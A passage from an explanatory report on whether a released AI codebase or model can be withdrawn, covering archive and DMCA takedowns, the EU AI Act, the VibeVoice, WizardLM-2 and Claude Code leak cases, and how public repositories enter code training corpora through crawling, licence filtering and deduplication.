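| arXiv | A paper that arXiv has not yet announced | Withdraw it; earlier versions stay readable |
| Zenodo | A record, within 30 days; later only if staff approve | Publish a new version |
| Software Heritage | Nothing directly; staff review legal requests | No option |
| Wayback Machine | Nothing directly; staff review requests and promise no result | No option |

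The team would have released its work in October, so the 72-hour and 30-day periods would be over by December. The team could still delete its own copies from GitHub, Hugging Face and PyPI in a few minutes.

### Why archives resist removal

The French research institute Inria is responsible for Software Heritage, an archive meant to preserve all publicly available source code and its development history. The archive collects code without screening it, so a repository can be archived without its owner knowing.

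Under French law, Inria is not liable for infringing copies as long as rights holders have a workable way to request their removal, according to Software Heritage's *Content policy*. In a copy of the policy on an Italian mirror, individuals are asked for their address, nationality, and date and place of birth, as well as a precise description of the material. If the staff consider the request legitimate, they have to remove the data from several separate systems. Software Heritage's *Document takedown request processing workflow* describes this as "a very involved process".

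Even then, the copies on the archive's mirrors remain. Other institutions run these mirrors under the laws of their own countries, so a removal in France does not automatically apply to them. According to Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors*, the French team emails mirror operators the address of the removed material and a general reason, such as "copyright violation", but withholds the request itself to protect the requester's privacy. Public mirror operators should block access to the material as soon as possible without deleting it. They then decide whether the reason is valid locally, and either delete the material or restore access.

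The archive is this cautious partly because it exists to preserve code, and its staff do not want one country's law to decide what everyone else can read. They say, for example, that they would have kept youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos that GitHub removed.

A list of removals can also lead people to the removed material. Suppose someone puts the home addresses of harassment victims in a repository, and the archive removes it. A harasser with access to a mirror could use the list to find the files and save them before the mirror deletes them. Keeping the list secret would not help much, because the archive regularly publishes copies of its dataset and anyone can compare two of them to see what has disappeared. Software Heritage therefore prefers to publish the list and have the mirrors block access quickly.

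The team is unlikely to get the archive to remove its copy. The archive responds to requests based on copyright infringement or data protection law, and keeping a copy of code released under Apache 2.0 does not infringe the team's copyright. An engineer whose private address was in one of the files would have a better case under data protection law.

The Wayback Machine saves web pages, which can include the repository's front page and the description of the architecture. A site or account owner can ask by email for pages to be excluded, giving their addresses and the period when the owner controlled them. Internet Archive's *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?* promises to review the request but doesn't guarantee that the pages will be excluded.

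### What can force other people to delete

Copyright holders usually try a takedown notice first, a formal demand that a host remove infringing material. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects hosts from liability for their users' infringements if they follow a set procedure. The copyright holder identifies the work and the copy, and declares a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law has authorised the use. The host then takes the copy down and tells the user. If the user objects with a counter notice, the host puts the copy back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright holder has gone to court.

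The team cannot honestly make that declaration about someone who follows the Apache licence, because the licence irrevocably authorises the use. If the team sent a notice anyway, the fork's owner could file a counter notice saying they have a licence. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* gives a notice against a licensed user as an example of a mistake that counter notices correct. A developer who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice may also have to pay damages.

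A DMCA notice might still remove a fork for a while, since hosts usually cannot tell whether a claim is true. GitHub processes hundreds of DMCA takedowns a month and receives thousands of automated, incomplete or inaccurate notices. But the team would be relying on the fork's owner not to object, and the notice would not affect the clones.

The team would have a real claim against someone who removed its copyright notices and published the code as their own work. But that person could restore the notices and keep distributing the code, so the claim would not get it off the internet either. Weights pose a further difficulty, because a takedown notice requires a copyright and it is unsettled whether weights are protected by copyright.

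Hosts can also remove material under their own rules, whatever the licence allows. GitHub removes private information that creates a specific security risk, such as passwords or identity numbers. It normally asks the repository's owner to remove it first, and disables the repository if the owner does not respond. It does not disable forks automatically, so the complainant has to find and list them. If a repository and its forks form a network of more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable the whole network if the complainant has checked a representative number of forks and believes that most of them contain the material.

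GitHub's removal policy would help the team if it had published a password, but not if it just regretted publishing the architecture. The policy excludes whole repositories that someone finds objectionable but that pose no specific security risk. A host could choose to make an exception for a model it considered dangerous, but the team would have no right to insist on it.

Governments can put more pressure on hosts. GitHub accepts removal requests from official agencies that identify the content and explain why it is illegal in their country. Where possible, GitHub blocks the content only in that country and publishes the request. A user in France might lose access to a repository that a user in Canada can still download.

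Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to bring the model into line with the act or reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation. It may discuss the matter with the provider first. Although these are called requests, a provider that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

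This power would not cover the team's release, since code and a description without trained weights are not a model. It would matter to a company that had published the weights of a large model, but its effect would depend on how people use the model. If they all use it through the company's own servers, the company can switch it off for everyone in the EU within hours.

Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can still delete its official copy, stop publishing updates and ask users to stop using the model. Many businesses would probably comply, as they would with a revoked licence. But the act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back from the people using it, taking it out of service or disabling it, and the company cannot do any of these to a file on a stranger's computer. The Commission's request also goes only to the provider, not to everyone who has a copy.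 National authorities can separately order a business to withdraw a risky AI product from the EU market, including one built on downloaded weights. But they have to know that the product exists and who sells it, and they are unlikely to find out about someone running the model privately at home.

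## What happened when AI releases were withdrawn?

Microsoft has at least twice published an AI model for anyone to download and then removed it. One model was online for about ten days and the other for a few hours, and people had already saved copies of both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a stronger legal position when it accidentally published the source code of one of its products in March 2026, because it had never given the public a licence to that code.

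### VibeVoice

VibeVoice turns a written script into a spoken conversation. It can produce up to 90 minutes of speech with four speakers and can clone a person's voice from an audio sample. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025 under the MIT licence. It came in two sizes, VibeVoice-1.5B and the larger VibeVoice-Large (also called 7B). The weights for VibeVoice-Large followed a day later.

Microsoft limited the larger model to research in its description of the release, which survives in *VibeVoice*, a later copy on Hugging Face. Microsoft wrote that the model was not "intended or licensed" for imitating real people without their recorded consent, for disinformation, or for changing someone's voice live on a call. The MIT licence has no such limits, so it is doubtful how far Microsoft's restrictions bind anyone. Microsoft also added an audible disclaimer and a hidden watermark to the model's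 audio.

According to the volunteer group vibevoice-community (2025), Microsoft had removed the repository and the models by 4 September. It restored the repository the next day without the text-to-speech code. Microsoft wrote on the repository's front page (*VibeVoice*, 2025) that it had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not describe what they had done.

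The volunteers had made a public backup of the code on 4 September, which the MIT licence allowed. They later added fine-tuning code, which lets users adapt the model to a new language or a particular voice. Their version can therefore do more than the one Microsoft withdrew. Other people have copied the backup. One copy, *ViPodspeak* by brenth82, still opens with the volunteers' notice about preserving the code.

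A Hugging Face user called aoi-ot uploaded the larger model's weights again just as quickly, and about a week later the site showed 18,200 downloads of that copy. The uploader of another copy, *VibeVoice 7B*, invites any rights holder who reads the licence differently to send Hugging Face a takedown notice.

Then people began to adapt the weights. cstr compressed the 19-gigabyte model into smaller versions that need less memory (*VibeVoice 7B GGUF*), and Bezzam converted it for Transformers, a popular library for running models (*VibeVoice-7B-hf*). AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* combines the smaller model from Microsoft's account, the larger one from aoi-ot's account and the code from the volunteers' repository for users of the studio's MAESTRO software. Someone who installs VibeVoice through MAESTRO may never learn that Microsoft withdrew part of it.

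Microsoft continued to develop the VibeVoice family after the withdrawal. In December 2025 it published VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, a small model that starts speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. Microsoft had listed a model of this kind as "on the way" before the withdrawal. The new model handles only one speaker and uses voices that Microsoft prepared in advance. According to the volunteers' documentation, Microsoft had removed voice cloning from it. The volunteers added support for the model to their own version one day after its release. In January 2026 Microsoft added VibeVoice-ASR, which transcribes up to an hour of recorded speech.

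Microsoft did not keep all of the original release offline. *VibeVoice-TTS*, a mirror of its documentation, marks the larger model as disabled but still links to the smaller one. By July 2026 the smaller model was also in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face. This model can clone voices too, and the volunteers' code runs it. A person who wants to imitate somebody's voice can therefore download the weights from Microsoft and the code from the volunteers.

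The number of downloads on Hugging Face gives some idea of where people now get these models:

| Model | Account | Downloads | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice-ASR | Microsoft | 701,000 | July 2026 |
| VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B | Microsoft | 649,000 | July 2026 |
| VibeVoice-1.5B | Microsoft | 35,100 | July 2026 |
| VibeVoice-Large | aoi-ot | 18,200 | September 2025 |
| VibeVoice-7B, compressed | cstr | 1,890 | May 2026 |

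Hugging Face's download count normally covers the past month, though aoi-ot's copy had been up for only about a week. One company's servers may also download the same model many times, so the number of downloads can exceed the number of users.

Still, Microsoft's two newer models, neither of which clones voices, are far more popular than anything left from the August release. The withdrawal doesn't deserve credit for this, because both would probably have found many users anyway. One is a transcription model, which serves a different purpose, and the other is a real-time model small enough to run on cheap hardware.

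After the withdrawal, Microsoft no longer distributed its best voice-cloning model or the code to run it. Casual users now have slightly more work to do, because they have to find a copy and decide whether they trust it. But anyone who already had the model, or was willing to search for a few minutes, could still use it. The *VibeVoice Technical Report*, which explains how the model works, is also still public, and Hugging Face lists 85 models that cite it.

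### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024 a team at Microsoft announced WizardLM-2, a family of chat models in three sizes, 7B, 70B and 8x22B. Microsoft deleted it a few hours later. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, citing The Information, reports that the team had "accidentally missed" the company's required toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or otherwise harmful text.

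By then several people had downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. A few hours is more than enough time to download it. The 7B model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which takes about 20 minutes to download on an ordinary 100-megabit connection.

One of the copies, *WizardLM-2 7B*, includes Microsoft's original description, which gives the licence as Apache 2.0, so people were entitled to share this size. Microsoft made it by further training a model from the French company Mistral. The same licence does not automatically apply to the family's other sizes, because developers often build different sizes on base models with different terms.

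The deletion achieved less than the one for VibeVoice. Microsoft wanted to test the model before the public could use it, but the public already had it. The description that came with the copy reports how well the model chats and reasons. The uploader added that Microsoft had taken the model down, but didn't say why. So someone who found this copy could use an untested model without learning that anybody had been worried about it.

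### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code is a program that developers use to give coding tasks to Anthropic's models. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published version 2.1.88 on npm, the JavaScript package registry, and accidentally included a 59.8-megabyte file called a source map. Programmers usually compress JavaScript before releasing it, which makes it hard to read. A source map connects the compressed code to the original, which helps them find bugs. Anyone could use this one to reconstruct about 512,000 lines of Anthropic's source code.

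The leak exposed the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, lets it use other programs and sets limits on what it does. It did not expose the weights of any Claude model. Anthropic blamed human error and said the leak involved no customer data or credentials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

Anthropic removed the faulty version from npm, but the code had spread on GitHub within hours, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Because Anthropic had never released this code under an open licence, it could truthfully state in a takedown notice that the copies were unauthorised. Microsoft could not have truthfully said the same about copies of VibeVoice that someone merely shared under the MIT licence.

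An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025, and somebody used the code to build OpenAGI, a coding assistant that worked without Anthropic's login. In a notice that GitHub (2025) published that March, Anthropic asked for the removal of OpenAGI and its forks. Anthropic answered "No" to the question on GitHub's form about whether the work has an open-source licence. GitHub took down 15 repositories. Anthropic sent another notice at about the same time, which GitHub applied to a network of 438 repositories.

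The takedown in 2026 was much bigger. GitHub initially reported that it had processed the takedown against an "entire network of 8.1K repositories", according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which quotes PC Mag. So 8,100 is the number of repositories that GitHub disabled, not the number of notices or leaked copies. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, is therefore misleading in writing that Anthropic submitted 8,100 notices, as is Freire (2026), in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, in writing that the requests removed over 8,000 copies of the leaked code.

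One notice can affect many repositories. According to GitHub figures that Jenkins cites, 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories in 2025, or about 18 per notice.

Anthropic soon reduced its request to one repository and 96 forks, about 1.2% of the repositories that GitHub had disabled. Many of the others had nothing to do with the leak. Thousands of people had forked Anthropic's official public repository for Claude Code. The repository with the leaked code was in the same fork network, an Anthropic representative said in a statement quoted by ForkLog. Because the network had more than 100 members and Anthropic had claimed that most of the forks infringed its copyright as much as the parent did, the rule described earlier allowed GitHub to disable the whole network.

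One affected developer, known as Theo, had only edited a skill (a set of instructions for Claude) in a fork of the official repository. Another developer's fork contained only skills, examples and documentation. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the company had not intended this and was working with GitHub to fix it. GitHub restored the other forks.

The takedowns made direct copies harder to find, as PiunikaWeb noted. But they could not remove private copies or files on hosts outside US jurisdiction. By then, a developer had also started rewriting the program.

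### The overnight rewrite

Sigrid Jin, a developer and heavy user of Claude Code, woke up at 4 a.m. on 31 March to many messages about the leak. Jin had the leaked code on a computer, and Jin's girlfriend was worried that Anthropic might sue. So Jin used Codex, OpenAI's competing coding tool, to rewrite the main features in another programming language, Python, and published the result before sunrise. This account comes from the project's front page, *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), which Jin published under the username instructkr.

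The project, later known as Claw Code, received about 100,000 stars in a day. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reports almost 100,000 forks, but that figure is probably the number of stars. The difference matters because each fork would be another copy of the code.

The rewrite was also less complete than some accounts suggest. After one night, Jin had a partial Python version that other people could improve. Jin said at the time that it was not yet a full replacement and had fewer working parts than the original, but Freire writes that the developer translated "the entire codebase".

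Jin called it a clean-room rewrite, but it lacked the usual separation between the people who study the original and those who write the new code. *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* (Gregg and Koustenis, 2026) describes a rewrite that had this separation, from the 1992 US case *Computer Associates v. Altai*. A software company found that an employee had copied a competitor's code. It took that employee off the project, locked the original away and had other programmers write a new version. The court found that the new version did not infringe copyright.

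Jin did not separate the two jobs. Jin reported studying the leaked code, and the session with Codex began with reading the structure of the original. An early version of the repository seems to have contained the leaked code itself, since Jin later explained the decision to stop tracking it there. The project also has a command that compares the rewrite with a local copy of the original to see how much is still missing. All of this would be useful evidence for Anthropic in court.

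That does not settle whether the rewrite is illegal. Under US law, Anthropic would have to prove that Jin copied its work and that the result is substantially similar to the parts that copyright protects. Copying looks fairly easy to prove, given what Jin has written, so a lawsuit would probably depend on the similarity.

Changing the programming language is not a complete defence. A translation can be a derivative work, which only the copyright owner may authorise, just as a novelist controls translations of a book. Courts also look beyond a program's exact text to its structure and organisation. Jin wrote that the Python version captured the "architectural patterns" of Claude Code and mirrored the names of its main subsystems. Anthropic could argue that Jin therefore took more than the general idea. Jin could answer that these features are functional, and that copyright does not protect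 methods.

Another problem for Anthropic is that AI wrote much of the original. Jenkins and Freire both cite reports that Claude Code produced about 90% of its own code, and US copyright protects only what humans create. Freire thinks Anthropic still has rights in the choices its engineers made when they selected, arranged and revised that code. But Jin can have infringed only the parts that copyright protects. This could also weaken a takedown notice against an exact copy, although such a copy would include whatever the engineers contributed.

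Even if the rewrite is lawful under copyright, Anthropic could try to sue over trade secrets. Gregg and Koustenis explain that such a case would depend on whether Anthropic took reasonable steps to keep the code secret and responded quickly when it got out, not on how similar the text is. Anthropic clearly responded quickly, but its claim to have taken reasonable steps is easier to challenge because it had leaked the same product's source code a year earlier.

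Lawyers also disagree about fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Freire sees a strong argument for Anthropic, because the rewrite could compete with the original and the source code was never meant to be public. *Google v. Oracle* supports the other side. In that 2021 decision, the US Supreme Court allowed Google to reproduce parts of the Java programming interface so that programmers could use skills they already had. Jenkins doubts the rewrite is transformative enough to benefit from that decision. Nobody had sued over the rewrite by 8 April 2026, and it was still online at the end of that month.

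Developers who publish code under an open licence can face the same problem. Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI* describes a developer who used AI to rewrite chardet, a Python library that had been under a copyleft licence for twenty years. The developer wrote a design document, started with an empty repository and told the AI not to look at the original code. The work took about five days, and the new version shares less than 1.3% of its code with the original. The developer then released it under a permissive licence, which freed its users from the copyleft terms.

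This was closer to a clean-room process than Jin's rewrite was, but the AI model had been trained on chardet. No court has decided whether a model can write an independent version of a program that was in its training data.

### Does withdrawal reduce use?

These cases show that copies can survive, but not how many people would have used the models if Microsoft had not withdrawn them. That would require download figures from before and after the withdrawal, and a way to estimate what would have happened without it.

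*Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three influential datasets of images of people. The creators of two of them, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, had taken them down in 2019 after criticism that they violated people's privacy. Other researchers continued to use both, often through copies or through new datasets made from the same images.

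This is better evidence than a few news stories because it comes from a systematic study of what researchers did after the withdrawal. But the study covers only published papers, so it would miss a company that used the images privately. It also cannot show how many researchers gave up on a dataset because the official link no longer worked, since those researchers wrote no paper that used it.

News coverage is biased in the other direction, towards withdrawals that failed. Journalists wrote about WizardLM-2 because it had spread after Microsoft deleted it. If a little-known developer deletes a model that nobody has saved, there is no story to report and no copy to find. To estimate how often withdrawal works, researchers would need to list a random sample of models while they are still public, wait for some developers to delete theirs, and then search for copies, though they would still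 miss private ones.

The withdrawal after the smaller Claude Code leak of 2025 may have worked reasonably well. GitHub removed the two networks of copies, and the code came from an early version of a product that Anthropic kept improving, so an old copy would have become less useful every month. But Anthropic could use takedown notices, and some people may have kept the code privately.

Popularity probably makes a large difference to whether a withdrawn release stays available. VibeVoice had volunteers who wanted to maintain it, people who converted it for other software, and thousands of users looking for a copy. Most of that demand seems to have gone to a few copies. aoi-ot's copy of the larger model had 18,200 downloads in about a week, while one duplicate of that copy had three in a month. A small team's architecture with three forks might attract no volunteers, and most people who heard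 about it later would find a dead link and give up.

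## How does a public repository enter a training corpus?

A program may have copied the team's repository even if nobody has forked it or remembers it. People who train coding models download hundreds of millions of public repositories, including many with no stars. The Stack v3, which Hugging Face released in July 2026, is the largest collection open to everyone, according to its makers. Its full version contains 113.7 terabytes of code from 224 million GitHub repositories. A cleaned version for training contains 15.9 terabytes, or about 4.9 trillion tokens, from 173 million repositories, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article about the release.

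Hugging Face has documented how it built the dataset, so a developer can follow a repository through each stage and see where it might be excluded.

### Finding and copying the repositories

A crawl, the automated collection of repositories or web pages, starts from a list of addresses. Hugging Face combined two lists. One came from GH Archive, a record of public GitHub events, and the other contained every GitHub address in Software Heritage's records in May 2025. GH Archive records each push of code to a public repository as an event, so a project can get onto the list even if only its author knows about it.

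A repository on the list may be gone by the time the crawler tries to download it. BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released the first version of *The Stack* in 2022. It took 220.92 million repository names from GH Archive but could download only 137.36 million repositories, according to a forum post about the dataset. The other 38% had presumably gone private, changed their names or disappeared. So a developer can keep a repository out by deleting it before the crawler arrives, provided the crawler gets its files from GitHub.

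For version 2 of The Stack, BigCode took 3.28 billion files from the Software Heritage archive as it stood in September 2023, instead of downloading them from GitHub, according to BigCode's *the-stack-v2*. Software Heritage keeps repositories that have vanished from GitHub, so a project could enter the dataset after its owner had deleted it there. BigCode removed unreachable and private repositories in a later update. For version 3, it went back to downloading from GitHub.

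The crawler for version 3 took a snapshot of only the latest commit on each repository's default branch (the version that visitors see first). If a developer publishes a password and removes it with an ordinary commit before the crawl, the password stays in the history and in everyone's clones, but the snapshot does not contain it.

The crawler skipped forks with fewer than five stars. That would probably have excluded the team's three forks, but the original would not have needed any stars to be included. The rule also misses copies that someone downloads and uploads as a new repository, because GitHub does not list them as forks.

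Finally, the crawler skipped binary files and anything over 5 megabytes, which excludes nearly all model weights. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* explains that the full dataset still lists the skipped files by name. Of the dataset's 43.9 billion file entries, 28.3 billion are "stubs" without the file's contents. The crawler never captured the contents of 13.5 billion of these. It did capture the contents of the other 14.8 billion, but the software could not identify their language. A stub gives the file's path and commit, so a user can fetch the file from GitHub, but only while the repository is online.

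A crawler of this kind would save the team's code, and its description of the architecture if that were in a Markdown file such as the README. If the description were a PDF, the dataset would contain only the file's name.

### Licences, filters and redaction

The next stage sorts files by licence. A program called ScanCode checks files with names such as LICENSE, COPYING or README for licences it can recognise. Any licence it finds applies to everything in that folder and its subfolders, so one Apache 2.0 file at the top of the team's repository would cover the whole project.

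Hugging Face keeps files with a permissive licence or no detected licence, and drops files with a non-permissive one, such as the GPL. This is legally odd, because the GPL at least lets people copy the code on certain conditions, while unlicensed files come with no public right of reuse, as *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out.

How unlicensed files are treated probably matters more than how GPL files are treated, because many people on GitHub never choose a licence. When BigCode built version 2, it found no repository-level licence recorded for 96.93% of repositories and had to search the files for one. It put the average share of permissively licensed files at about 10%.

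The first release of BigCode's dataset The Stack included code under three weak copyleft licences, which place milder conditions on derivatives than the GPL does. According to the paper *The Stack*, version 1.1 dropped these three licences and extended the list of permissive licences from 18 to 193.

The full version of the dataset stops roughly here, apart from marking the duplicates. The training version goes through further filters meant to remove files that would teach a model little. The filters drop:

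- most files in which less than a quarter of the characters are letters
- code with an average line length above 100 characters, or any line above 1,000
- files with large blocks of encoded data
- files marked as automatically generated

An ordinary Python file that defines a new model architecture would pass all of these.

Another program, StarPII, then looks for email addresses, names, passwords, access keys and IP addresses and replaces them with placeholders, though it misses some. Hugging Face does this only for the training version. The full version contains the files as the crawler found them, and Hugging Face warns that they may include working credentials. A developer who published a key before August 2025 should assume that it is in a public dataset, even if the repository is no longer online.

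In the last step, Hugging Face puts the files of each repository back together. Earlier code models mostly learned from single files, but coding agents have to work across whole projects, and a model can learn how one file uses another only if it is trained on both together. Version 2 of the dataset recorded which files belonged together but gave users only identifiers, which they had to use to request the text from Software Heritage. Version 3 includes the text in the download, so the dataset no longer depends on anyone else's copy.

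### How the pipeline spots copies

Much of the code on GitHub is copied. About 40% of the permissively licensed files in version 2 of The Stack were exact or near duplicates. If a corpus builder left them all in, much of a model's training would be on copies of the same popular files. The original paper, *The Stack*, reports that removing near-duplicates significantly improved small coding models in every experiment.

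A program can easily find exact copies by calculating a hash of each file's contents, then keep one file per hash. But changing a single character changes the hash, so this method misses files that are almost the same. Near-deduplication catches those too, by breaking each file into overlapping sequences of five tokens and measuring how many of them two files share.

Let A be the set of sequences in one file and B the set in the other. Their Jaccard similarity is

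J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of sequences that appear in both files, divided by the number that appear in at least one. It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Hugging Face treats two files as near-duplicates if J is at least 0.7.

Suppose a file has 500 such sequences, all distinct, and a stranger copies it and replaces ten widely separated tokens. Each token belongs to at most five sequences, so at most 50 change. If all 50 do, the two files share 450 sequences and each has 50 that the other lacks, for a total of 550. J is then 450/550, or about 0.82, and the pipeline treats the copy as a duplicate.

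If the stranger replaces forty tokens, up to 200 sequences change. If all 200 change, the files share 300 of 700 sequences, J falls to about 0.43, and the copy stays in the corpus as a separate file. At that rate, the eighteenth edit is enough to keep the copy, because J drops just below 0.7. Renaming a single variable that occurs forty times would make all forty replacements, and the program would run exactly as before.

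Other projects use different thresholds. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025), which uses the same method to remove repeated warnings about software bugs, sets it at 0.95. In our example, three isolated edits would be enough for a copy to avoid removal at that threshold.

Comparing every pair of files directly would take far too long. The 3.28 billion files in version 2 form about five billion billion pairs. The pipeline therefore uses a shortcut called MinHash, which reduces each file to a short signature:

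1. A hash function turns each five-token sequence in the file into a number that looks random.
2. The program keeps only the smallest of these numbers.
3. It repeats this with 256 different hash functions, which gives the file a signature of 256 numbers.

For any one hash function, the chance that two files have the same smallest number equals J. This is because the smallest number across both files is equally likely to come from any of their sequences, and both files have it as their smallest only if they both contain that sequence. The share of matching numbers in two signatures therefore estimates J. The copy with ten edits should match the original in about 209 of the 256 positions, and the copy with forty edits in about 110. The threshold of 0.7 corresponds to 180 matching positions.

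*Code2Doc* (2025) notes that MinHash is an unbiased estimator, so on average it neither overestimates nor underestimates similarity. With 256 numbers per signature, the typical error near the threshold is about 0.03, which could change the result for a borderline pair but not for either of the two examples. The program then uses an index to find files whose signatures partly match, and compares only those pairs.

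Hugging Face joins matching pairs into clusters. If file A matches B and B matches C, all three go in one cluster, even if the similarity between A and C is below 0.7. The training version keeps one file from each cluster, taken from the repository with the most stars. Hugging Face breaks ties by number of forks, then by licence, then by which repository is older.

The surviving copy therefore doesn't have to be the original. If a mirror of the team's code became more popular than the team's own repository, the training set would contain the mirror's copy under the mirror's name. The full version keeps all the copies and gives every cluster a number. Anyone who has one copy of a file, including a stranger who wants the code, can use this number to find the others.

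### Other collections of code

The Stack v3 is one of several overlapping crawls. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate archive of about 192 million public GitHub repositories, downloaded up to October 2025. Like The Stack v3, it keeps only the latest commit on the default branch. But it keeps about half the files in each group of near-duplicates, rounded up, where The Stack v3 keeps one. After cleaning and deduplication, 3.98 billion files remained.

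They then trained programs to pick out files that contain real algorithms. Only 3.7% of the Python files had an algorithm as their main purpose, so the programs also searched for useful logic in the rest. A file that defines a new kind of model layer would have a good chance of being selected, because it consists mostly of explicit computation.

The chip company Nvidia trains its own Nemotron language models and publishes much of the training data. All the source code used to train one of these models came from GitHub, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025). Nvidia modelled its licence filter on BigCode's but accepts fewer licences. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), which reuses the data, describes all the real code in it as permissively licensed. A project without a licence can therefore enter The Stack v3 but should not enter Nvidia's corpus. The team's Apache 2.0 project could enter both.

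Nvidia has updated this corpus twice. The first update, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), added recent code up to 15 April 2025 and repositories that the earlier collection had missed. The second added 173 billion tokens of code from GitHub up to 30 September 2025, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). For the second update, Nvidia published only the repository name, file path and shortened commit hash of each file. Outsiders have to fetch the text themselves, or find another copy if the owner has deleted the repository. Deletion therefore limits who can use this dataset, but it does not affect the copy that Nvidia trained on.

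One file can also turn into several. For Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia had another company's language model rewrite all its Python files in a cleaner style and translate them into C++. The model also wrote questions and answers about the newly collected code, conversations between a student and a teacher, and code reviews. Nvidia found that training on the rewritten and translated code improved its models.

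Other developers then train on the resulting data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained on Nvidia's real code, with three passes in the main training phase and one in the final phase, and on five kinds of synthetic data generated from that code. *daVinci-LLM* combined Nvidia's data with its own crawl of GitHub.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) starts from Nvidia's repositories too, but trains on each as one long document. It normally keeps a repository only if at least 20% of its code files import another file from the same project. The README comes first, followed by the other files, each placed close to the ones it imports. If the team's repository went through this process, the model would train on the plain-language description of the architecture just before the code that implements it. The process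 would remove the licence notices at the top of the files before training.

Some developers want the documentation more than the code. *MidTool* (2026), a project that teaches models to use software tools, takes only folders such as "docs", "examples" and "tutorials" from repositories that have passed its quality checks.

### Exercises made from repositories

A repository can also enter a corpus as exercises generated from its files. Tu and colleagues had a language model turn each selected file into a programming exercise with a task, an analysis, a solution and possible tests. The task has to make sense without the original file. The process produced about 150 billion tokens.

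They tested the exercises on a model with one billion weights, trained on 10 billion tokens in each version of the experiment. When they replaced half of the selected code with exercises, the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt rose by about 8 percentage points on both coding benchmarks. A gain of this size gives other developers a good reason to do the same. Turning code into exercises also means that an algorithm from a deleted repository can survive in a corpus in a form that looks nothing like the original file.

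In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The developer needs tasks that a program can mark, and software projects already come with tests. A common way to build a task is to find a commit that fixed a bug, along with a test that failed before the fix and passes after it. The model gets a description of the problem and the project as it was just before the fix. It edits the files, and a program runs the tests to see whether the bug is gone. If a project has no suitable bugs in its history, the developer can break working code and ask the model to repair it.

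SWE-bench, a benchmark that Nvidia used to evaluate Nemotron 3 Nano, has the same form but measures a model's ability instead of training it.

Tasks of this kind need more of a repository than The Stack v3 collects. The developer has to go back to old commits, install everything the project depends on and get the tests to run. This produces a working copy of the project, usually packed in a container (a file that holds a program with everything it needs), that still runs if the original is no longer on GitHub.

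The team's repository is a much less attractive candidate than a mature library with thousands of tests. It is two months old and probably has few tests and hardly any documented bug fixes. But its code could easily become a written exercise, which requires only one good file.

### Web pages and papers

Text about the architecture can get into a corpus even if the repository doesn't. Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly copies a large part of the public web and publishes the copies for free. Its July 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages, including 603 million at addresses it had not visited before, according to Common Crawl's *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). These crawls can include a project's GitHub page, a blog post about the project, or a tutorial that quotes half the project's code.

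Nvidia extracted 428 billion tokens from Common Crawl pages that contain code. It converted each page to plain text, preserving the layout of the code, and used a language model to remove menus and other clutter. A classifier then dropped pages that were not really about programming. Nvidia's description of this process does not mention checking licences, so GPL code that its licence filter would remove from a repository might still come in through a web page that quotes it.

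Nvidia also gave a language model scientific and technical pages from the web and had it write articles that explain an advanced algorithm and implement it in Python. A clear blog post about the team's architecture could in principle lead to a new implementation that the team has never seen.

Papers are another source of training data. BigCode trained its StarCoder2 models on arXiv papers, GitHub issues and software documentation as well as code. The Stack v3 leaves such material out, but anyone who trains on it can add papers from elsewhere. An architecture's paper may matter more than its code, because it explains the idea in words and equations. arXiv keeps the earlier versions of a withdrawn paper online, so a later crawl can still collect them.

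### How long does it take?

Suppose another developer published a small project under the MIT licence in June 2025. GH Archive recorded the first push, and Hugging Face's crawler downloaded the project by 7 August. The developer deleted it in September. About ten months later, in July 2026, Hugging Face released The Stack v3, which it has distributed since. The dataset includes the project's code unless the developer opted out.

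Whether other corpora contain the same project depends on their dates:

| Corpus | Collection ended | Publication | Could it contain the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's first GitHub update | 15 April 2025 | December 2025 | No, the project did not exist yet |
| The Stack v3 | 7 August 2025 | July 2026 | Yes |
| Nvidia's second GitHub update | 30 September 2025 | June 2026 | Only if Nvidia copied it before the deletion |
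| UltraData-Code | October 2025 | October 2026 | Only if the download came before the deletion |
| Common Crawl, July 2026 | 25 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | Not from GitHub, but perhaps from a page that quotes it |

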